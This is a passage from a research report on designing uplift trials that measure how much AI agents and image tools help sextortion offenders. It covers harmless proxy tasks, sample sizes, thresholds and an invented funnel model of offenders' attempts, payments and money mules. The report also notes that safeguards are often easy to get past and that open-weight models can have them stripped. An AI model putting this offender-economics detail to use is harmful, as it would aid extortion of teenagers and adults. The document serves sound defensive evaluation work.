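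That comparison suits a decision about one release, but it can hide a gradual change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model made offenders 10% more productive than the one before, no single test would look alarming, but after eight releases offenders would be more than twice as productive (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

A sextortion trial should have three groups: one without generative AI, one with the best free model, and one with the new model being tested. Comparing the new model with the free one shows what its release would add, and comparing it with no AI shows how much generative AI has changed the crime in total.

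*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the AI by itself. This matters for sextortion because an offender could have an AI agent run entire conversations. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who had access to models, so a test of assisted novices could underestimate what an automated operation can do.

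### Harmless tasks for informed adults

Nobody in the trial should send or receive an intimate image, and nobody under 18 should take part. The task has to involve persuading a stranger to do something slightly against their own interest, but it must cause no harm if the persuasion succeeds.

An evaluation could give each adult volunteer a secret word and a £5 bonus, £1 of which they would lose if they revealed the word to a chat partner. Other participants would play the offender and try to obtain the word by befriending the volunteers. The volunteers would know from the start that some partners had a hidden aim and that AI might have written the messages.

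Warning people makes them more suspicious, so fewer would reveal the word than if the researchers had deceived them. The comparison between groups would still be fair, because everyone would get the same warning. But it could understate or overstate the uplift for people who had no warning, for example if suspicious people are especially good at spotting AI.

For images, participants could edit photos of consenting, fully clothed adults, such as by changing a jacket or moving the person to a different room. Independent judges would then try to pick out the edited photos. This would measure realism and how much labour the model saves, but the results may overstate or understate how well the model produces nude images.

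It is uncertain how well any substitute task predicts success at real sextortion. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar ones, and suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation (R² above 0.25). If success at the secret-word task predicted success at raising a donation or getting someone to install an app, the task would probably be measuring a general ability to win compliance. But a task that only just met this standard would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and no ethical study could test whether it predicts success at blackmail itself.

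### Measuring more than success

The laboratory trial found signs of a benefit from AI because it recorded time and intermediate steps as well as who finished. Completion alone would have shown no benefit. A sextortion trial could similarly record whether the target replied, whether they were still talking after an hour, and whether they revealed the word.

Other outcomes would capture ways in which AI could help even if the success rate stayed the same:

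- **Labour:** how many minutes the participant spent on each conversation, leaving out time when the AI worked alone.
- **Cost:** the price of the AI and other tools, plus wages, for each success.
- **Volume:** how many conversations the participant kept going in a fixed period.
- **Quality:** how natural the messages seemed to judges who did not know which group had written them.
- **Trust:** how much the target said they trusted their partner before learning the truth.

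Participants' skill with AI also affects the results. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of those who had AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. An offender who uses a chatbot every day might get much more help from it, so a trial should either recruit experienced users or report their results separately.

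### Why success per conversation misses volume

A trial that gives each participant one target cannot detect whether AI lets them hold more conversations, however many people it recruits. Here is an invented result for a four-hour session:

| Invented result for one session | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations held | 12 | 60 |
| Labour per conversation | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
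| Success per conversation | 25% | 15% |
| Total successes | 3 | 9 |

The success rate per conversation is lower with AI, yet participants achieved three times as much in the same afternoon.

Giving everybody 12 targets would hide the effect too, because the AI group would run out of people to talk to after 48 minutes of work. There have to be more targets than the fastest participant can handle.

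If each of the 79 participants in the AI group held 60 conversations with human volunteers, that group alone would need 4,740 conversations, which would be expensive. Researchers could instead have AI play most of the targets and include five human volunteers in each session, without telling the participant which targets were human. The simulated targets would create a realistic workload, and researchers could measure how often the humans comply when the participant is dividing their attention among dozens of chats. Two groups of 79 would then need 790 conversations with humans.

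### How many people the trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a participant obtains the secret word, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the expected success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level. The value of z₂ depends on the power they want, and is 0.84 for 80%.

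Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and researchers want to detect a rise to 40%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.20² = 78.4

They would need 79 people in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, they would need far more:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The effect is a quarter of the size, but the trial has to be about 14 times as large, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median total sample of 110 people, which would be too small to detect even the rise from 20% to 40%.

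The number of volunteers needed also depends on the starting rate. If warnings made volunteers so careful that only 5% gave up the word without AI, detecting a doubling to 10% would take 432 people in each group, compared with 79 for a doubling from 20% to 40%. The laboratory trial's planners misjudged the starting rate, so a sextortion trial should begin with a pilot to measure it.

#### Two opposite views of acceptable error

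Researchers disagree about which mistakes to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about false alarms and recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes. Each choice makes the trial larger:

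| Significance level and power | People per group, 20% to 40% | People per group, 20% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 80% | 79 | About 1,090 |
| 5% and 95% | 130 | About 1,810 |
| 0.5% and 80% | 134 | About 1,850 |
| 0.5% and 95% | 199 | About 2,750 |

For a developer's internal decision about extra monitoring, 5% significance and 95% power seems the better choice, because a false alarm would only cause some unnecessary checks. A public claim that a model makes blackmail easier should meet the stricter standard, because other people will repeat it for years.

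#### Volume needs fewer people

A count contains more information than a yes or no, so a trial can detect a change in volume with fewer participants. Suppose people without AI hold 12 conversations per session, with a standard deviation of 6, and researchers want to detect a rise to 18. If results vary equally in both groups, the calculation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6² + 6²) ÷ 6² ≈ 16

AI would probably make the results vary more, because some participants would learn to run many chats and others would hardly use it. If the standard deviation in the AI group were 12, the trial would need 40 people per group. Either way, a trial with 79 people per group could measure volume well.

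Studying organised groups would require more participants because the formula would then give the number of teams needed. Two groups of 79 four-person teams would require 632 people.

### Deciding in advance what result would matter

Before collecting any data, researchers should write down which outcome they care about most and how large a change in it would call for action. Otherwise, they can measure a dozen outcomes and pick whichever one supports the conclusion they wanted.

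Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. That threshold is much too high for a crime as common as sextortion. A 50% increase in successes per session might be a reasonable trigger for further safeguards.

Ratios are also unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. Under the same proposal, if nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite and the result counts as a new capability. In a small trial, this could easily happen by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 people in a comparison group will manage it (0.95²⁰). Reporting the success rates alongside the ratio would make this mistake easier to spot.

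A result with no significant difference does not show that a model is safe. If 20% of people succeeded in both groups of 79, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 12 percentage points either side of zero, so AI could still have raised the true rate from 20% to 32%. To support a claim of safety, the whole interval should fall below the threshold set in advance. This is called an equivalence test.

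The laboratory trial shows how the threshold affects the conclusion. Hong and colleagues pooled their five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so if the threshold were 1.5, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed it.

The plan should also cover what to do if the result is unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices developing biological weapons. For sextortion, a milder response to an unclear result would be sensible, with closer monitoring and a larger trial but no delay to the release.

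### Whether the results would apply to real offenders

Volunteers in a university study differ from offenders in motivation as well as skill. An offender with rent or a debt to pay may work 12 hours a day for months and will learn which uses of AI are effective. A volunteer in a four-hour session will learn much less. Performance bonuses and repeated sessions would make the trial more realistic. But volunteers may also be better educated than many offenders, and the review of AI and biological risk suggests that some background knowledge helps people get more out of a model.

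The targets are a bigger problem. An adult who might lose £1 is under much less pressure than a 15-year-old who believes his classmates are about to see him naked. The trial could show whether an agent helps someone win trust or hold more conversations, but not how it performs once a victim is frightened. Simulated teenagers would not solve this, because a language model playing a scared boy produces text that resembles the accounts it learned from, which come from the minority of victims who wrote about what happened.

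Results also go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared almost six months later. Two new models came out during the trial, and the AI group received both. This was realistic, but it meant the trial measured a changing mixture of models. A company testing its own model can avoid this by keeping one version fixed until the trial ends. Outside researchers would need the company to guarantee access to that version.

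Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores, to avoid repeating a full trial for every release. This would first require trials of several different models, and there are none for sextortion. The predictions would also be least reliable for a model much more capable than those already tested, which is when a developer would most want them.

Stating the findings carefully would limit these problems. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming the population, the comparison, the outcome and the period in every claim. An evaluation might report, for example, that among adults new to the task, four-hour sessions with this model produced 40% more successes than sessions with translation software and a written guide. That result would not show that AI makes sextortion 40% worse.

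### Separate tests for safeguards and open-weight models

A friendly chat about a secret word will rarely trigger a model's safeguards, so the trial measures what the model can do but misses any protection from refusals to write threats or sexual messages. Developers' existing refusal tests can measure that protection if they include long conversations and requests that hide their purpose.

If a model shows high uplift in the trial but its safeguards reliably stop it from helping once a conversation turns into blackmail, the remaining risk is mostly in the early stages. If the safeguards fail, the trial result is closer to what an offender would get. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

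For an open-weight model, the relevant test is one without safeguards, because anyone can download the model and remove them. In the fraud tests by Mai and colleagues, 22.5% of answers from models with their safeguards removed contained material ready for immediate use or better, compared with 5.6% of answers overall.

### Protecting participants and staff

An independent ethics committee should approve the trial, as one did for the laboratory study, and volunteers should be able to leave at any time without losing their pay. A trial with 500 volunteers could include about 70 who have received threats to share their intimate images, based on the rate found in Henry and Umbach's ten-country survey. The consent form should therefore mention image-based blackmail plainly, and a trained person should be available afterwards.

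It would also be hard to justify a trial that turned the 79 people playing offenders into skilled manipulators, even if nearly all of them were harmless. Using a task with no sexual content and keeping the agent on the researchers' own computers would limit what they could take away.

An evaluation may distress staff more than volunteers. Staff have to read the transcripts of safeguard tests, and the specialists who help write the tests may spend weeks with real case files. Teams can rotate this work, use software to sort material before a person sees it, and offer routine counselling. Tests that might create illegal images also need the legal authorisation covered earlier.

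#### What to publish

Secrecy has already made uplift studies hard to interpret. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that company reports often do not state whether participants had a day or a week for a task. But a full account of a sextortion trial could show offenders which uses of AI work best.

Researchers can safely publish most of what readers need: the sample size, the baseline, the time allowed, the outcomes and the results with their margins of error. They can hold back the transcripts and the exact instructions given to the agent. The fraud tests' prompts and detailed scoring rules are available only to verified researchers who ask for them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes run a restricted register of plans written before a trial, where reviewers could check that nobody had changed the threshold later.

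In computer security, researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty product privately and publish once the maker has fixed it. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, explain that this works badly for sexual images made without consent because the operator of a nudify tool profits from the ability that researchers would report. Researchers could warn a chatbot's developer, but for a nudify tool they would have to warn regulators, payment firms or app stores instead.

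### Cheaper tests and when to use them

The sextortion trial would take much less participant time than the laboratory trial, with 632 hours for 158 people in four-hour sessions, compared with more than 22,000 hours in total. But recruiting the targets and running the review would still take months, so developers need something quicker for routine use.

Expert scoring is the most developed alternative. For the fraud tests, police and policy specialists helped write a six-point scale for how usable each answer was, and another model graded 20,088 answers. About 88% of them refused or gave only generic information. A developer can rerun such a test on every new model in a few hours.

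But it does not measure uplift, because the experts judged from experience what a web search would have found, and nobody ran the searches. Expert predictions of uplift can also be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group finished them.

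The fraud tests also covered only text. The AI Security Institute says more research is needed on the uplift from models that produce images, audio and video, and it plans to extend its crime tests to them.

Simulated targets are better suited to measuring volume. Researchers can run thousands of conversations overnight, compare several models, and find out how many chats one person can supervise before quality drops. Success rates from these conversations are much less reliable, because AI systems do not respond to persuasion as people do. A small sample of human volunteers could show how far off the simulated rates are. If simulated targets revealed the secret word in 40% of chats and humans in 10%, researchers would know not to trust the 40%. If five agents still ranked in the same order by success rate with simulated targets as with humans, developers could use the simulations to compare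 models.

A developer could run the expert-scored test on every model and the simulated test on any model that scores noticeably higher than its predecessor. A trial with human volunteers would make sense if volume rises sharply in the simulations, or if the developer is about to release the model's weights, since it can't take them back.

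## From a test result to an estimate of harm

An uplift trial might find that an AI agent gets 50% more strangers to reply. That would not mean 50% more harm, because harm also depends on later stages that the trial left out. To estimate harm from the result, researchers need to know roughly how many people drop out at each stage, how much the rest pay, and what limits the offender. Most evidence on these points concerns money, so the method works best for financial sextortion.

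### What mass emails earned

Bulk sextortion emails have left unusually good payment data because they demanded Bitcoin, and Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, studied 4.3 million of these emails and looked up the 12,533 Bitcoin addresses in them. Only 245 had received any money. The researchers added other addresses that the same spammers probably controlled, then removed transfers among the spammers and amounts outside the range the emails demanded.

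That left 2,346 payments worth about $1.35 million over 11 months in 2018 and 2019, an average of $576 each. The true total could be higher, because the spammers may have used addresses the researchers never saw.

The share of recipients who paid can't be calculated from these figures. A spam filter had stopped every email in the collection, so the payments came from people who received other copies. Dividing 2,346 by 4.3 million would compare the payers with people who never saw the threat.

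Paquet-Clouston and colleagues estimated costs by assuming that the spammers paid $10,000 a month to rent a network of hijacked computers, enough to send 100 million emails. That would total $110,000, or about 8% of revenue. If the spammers sent that many emails each month, about one in 470,000 led to a payment, and they still made a profit of around $1.2 million. When an attempt costs almost nothing, offenders can profit even if nearly everyone they frighten pays nothing. Cheap fabricated images could make other kinds of sextortion work somewhat more like this.

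The spammers demanded more in English (an average of $745) than in Spanish ($249), but they reused the same Bitcoin addresses across campaigns, so they apparently did not track which threats worked. An estimate that assumes offenders make the best possible use of a new tool may therefore be too high.

### Demands, payments and losses

Offenders usually ask for much more than they get, so an estimate of losses based on demands would be several times too high. The median demand in the forum reports that Edwards and Hollely analysed was $700. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, says payments from minors may be only $10 to $50, while adults typically pay $500 to $2,500. It also describes an indictment alleging that one group tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people and obtained about $1.9 million through payment apps, or 28% of what it demanded.

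Financial losses are an especially poor measure of harm to teenagers, because a tool that doubled the number of teenage victims would barely change the total. In 2025, people who gave their age in sextortion complaints to the FBI reported losing $44.2 million. Those under 20 made 18% of these complaints but had 3% of the losses, while people aged 60 and over made 10% of the complaints and had 34% of the losses.

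The FBI's complainants under 20 lost $115 on average, which is above FinCEN's range for minors even though the average includes people who paid nothing. Possible reasons are that some victims pay several times, the FBI's group includes 18- and 19-year-olds, and people who lose more may be more likely to file a complaint.

### How many victims pay

No study follows a batch of sextortion attempts from first contact to payment. The available figures start from different groups of people:

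| Source | Group | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Wolbers and colleagues | Australian teenagers who received a financial demand | About 18% |
| Thorn's 2024 survey | Young Americans who received a demand for money | About 33% |
| Thorn and NCMEC | CyberTipline reports that describe any effect on the victim | 38% |

The second figure combines two of Thorn's results. Of 285 victims, 60 said the offender wanted money, and about 20 (7%) said they paid. If all 20 were among the 60, a third of those asked for money paid. Because the sample is so small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 21% to 45%.

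The 38% is probably too high for victims in general. Only 9% of the reports that Thorn and NCMEC analysed described any effect on the victim, and payment counted as an effect. Reports that mention a payment make up about 3% of all the reports, but that figure is certainly too low, because many reports don't state whether the victim paid.

A payment rate between 15% and 35% would fit both surveys. But the surveys mix real and fabricated images, and nobody has measured the rate for fakes alone.

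### A model of the stages

The simplest model multiplies the number of attempts by the share of people who survive each stage:

payers = attempts × share who reply × share for whom an image exists × share who pay

The numbers in this example are invented. An offender contacts 1,000 people, and 20% of them reply. Of those 200, 25% send an image, so the offender can threaten 50 people. Of those 50, 30% pay, which is 15 people.

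Now suppose the offender also fabricates images of the other 150 people who replied and threatens them, and 5% of them pay. That adds 7.5 payers on average, raising the total from 15 to 22.5. The number of people threatened quadruples from 50 to 200, while the number who pay rises by half.

The table compares this with an agent that gets 50% more people to reply but does nothing else.

| Invented scenario | Replies | People threatened | Payers | Share of those threatened who pay |
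|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 200 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Fabricated images added | 200 | 200 | 22.5 | 11% |
| Agent that gets more replies | 300 | 75 | 22.5 | 30% |
| Agent and fabricated images | 300 | 300 | 33.75 | 11% |

The agent and the fabricated images earn the offender the same amount, but the images put 125 more people under threat. A developer who judged the two tools by the offender's income would treat them as equally harmful.

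How far income understates the harm depends on how much harm a fake threat does compared with a real one. If they do equal harm, the total quadruples, from 50 units to 200. If a fake does a fifth as much harm, the total rises by 60%, to 80 units (50 + 150 × 0.2). In this example, income understates the harm if a fake does more than a sixth as much harm as a real threat. It probably does, given how distressed some victims of fakes have been, but researchers have not measured the ratio.

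#### When the stages affect each other

In the last row of the table, the two tools' effects multiply because they work at different stages (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as many payers). The effects of tools that work at the same stage overlap. If the agent instead increased the number of people who send a real image from 50 to 75 of the 200, only 125 would be left for fabrication. The total would be 28.75 payers, or 1.92 times the original number.

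The extra people an agent persuades to reply may also differ from those who would have replied anyway, and a trial that measured only replies would not detect this. If the extra 100 were warier and only half as likely to send an image, they would add 3.75 payers instead of 7.5, and a 50% uplift in replies would become a 25% uplift in payers.

Fakes could also weaken the offender's real threats, if victims think their friends will dismiss any nude picture as AI. If the payment rate for real images fell from 30% to 15%, the offender would be back to 15 payers while threatening four times as many people, and police who tracked payments would see no change.

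#### From one offender to the whole crime

In the example so far, the offender uses the tool for every attempt. If offenders used fabricated images in this way for only a fifth of all attempts, the total number of payers would rise by 10% and the number of people threatened by 60%. Any national estimate therefore needs a figure for adoption, and there is little evidence on which to base one.

The model also counts each payer once, though many face further demands. For coercive sextortion, the last stage would be the share of victims who comply. The model would also need a loop, because a victim who sends another image gives the offender more to threaten them with.

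### When moving money is the bottleneck

Offenders abroad often cannot collect payments directly, so they use money mules, people who receive the money and pass it on, knowingly or not. According to FinCEN, mules who knowingly take part typically keep 20%.

A fee like this reduces the offender's income but does not cancel uplift. If every payer sends $50, the offender keeps $600 from 15 payers and $900 from 22.5, which is still a 50% increase.

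A limit on how many payments the mules can handle has a different effect. Suppose their accounts can take only 15 payments before a bank closes them. The offender who adds fabricated images now has 22.5 willing payers but can collect from only 15, so his income does not rise. If he still contacts all 1,000 people, he threatens 200 of them without earning any more.

He might instead stop once the accounts are full. With fabricated images, he would need about 667 attempts to find 15 payers and would threaten 133 people, still far more than 50. With the agent that gets more replies, he would also need 667 attempts but would threaten only 50 people. In that case the bottleneck prevents the extra harm as well as the extra income, and he only saves time.

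It is unclear whether mules are this scarce. Their 20% fee makes moving money costly, but offenders who can pay it may find as many mules as they need. If AI produced more paying victims than the existing mules could handle, the mules' fee should rise, and police could look for this in seized messages. A crackdown on mule accounts would also raise the fee, so police would need to compare the timing of any rise with the timing of crackdowns.

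Blocking one payment method would probably slow offenders only for a while. Western Union was the method in 74% of the forum reports that Edwards and Hollely studied, but in 26% of those since the start of 2022, when PayPal was equally common. In Thorn's survey, 79% of the young people whose offender wanted money said the offender asked for it through a payment app, and 23% mentioned gift cards.

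Other offenders, particularly those working alone, may run out of time before they run out of money mules. FinCEN says that most work alone or in small groups.

### Records that would test the estimate

Better records could replace the invented numbers. No organisation sees every stage, so several would have to contribute:

| What to record | What it would show | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
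| Strangers contacted and replies received, for each account closed for sextortion | How many attempts lead to a conversation | Messaging platforms |
| Whether the victim ever sent an image | How many threats rely on something else | Hotlines and police |
| Whether the offender's image was real, borrowed, fabricated or never shown | Whether fakes replace other methods or add victims | Hotlines and police |
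| Whether the victim paid, how often and how much | The payment rate for each kind of image | Hotlines, banks and payment apps |
| How many accounts received the money, and the mule's fee | Whether moving money is a bottleneck | Banks, payment apps and police |
| AI tools found on a suspect's device or in a company's logs | How many offenders use AI, and at which stage | Police and AI companies |

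The payment rate would help tell apart the tools in the worked example, because fabricated images would lower it and an agent that only increased the number of replies would not.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. The forum's report form has a field for how much the offender demanded but, as Edwards and Hollely point out, none for whether the victim paid. Any form that adds this field should have separate options for "no" and "not asked", because a blank could mean either.

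FinCEN has asked US financial institutions to include a standard sextortion keyword when they report suspicious transactions, which should make these reports much easier to count. But a bank cannot tell from a transfer whether the image was fake, and it may not recognise the crime at all, because offenders increasingly tell victims to label payments as something innocent. Payment firms have also differed in what they report to NCMEC. According to the 2024 study by Thorn and NCMEC, PayPal was filing sextortion reports, but the owner of Cash App, the payment service mentioned most often in reports, was either not registered or filed nothing substantial.

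The FBI's label for complaints that mention AI could eventually show a trend, but PPC Land notes that the FBI did not track it in 2024. The label would be much more useful if the FBI published the number of sextortion complaints that carry it, separately from other extortion.

Platforms are the only organisations that routinely see failed sextortion attempts. They should not rely on complaints to find these attempts, because only 24% of the victims in Thorn's survey had reported the offender to the app or platform. Once a platform confirms that an account belongs to a sextortion offender, it can count everyone the account contacted, including those who never replied. It could publish monthly totals without revealing anything about individual users. Encryption would hide what people said, but the platform might still know how many strangers the account had messaged.

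Seized phones could provide data for almost the whole model, since they may hold failed conversations as well as successful ones. US Homeland Security Investigations made 232 arrests from sextortion tips between October 2021 and July 2025, according to FinCEN. If investigators counted the attempts, replies, images, threats and payments on even 50 offenders' devices, researchers could measure the rate at every stage. They would still need to check these rates against the platforms' counts, because offenders who get caught may be less careful than the rest, and some will have deleted their failed conversations.
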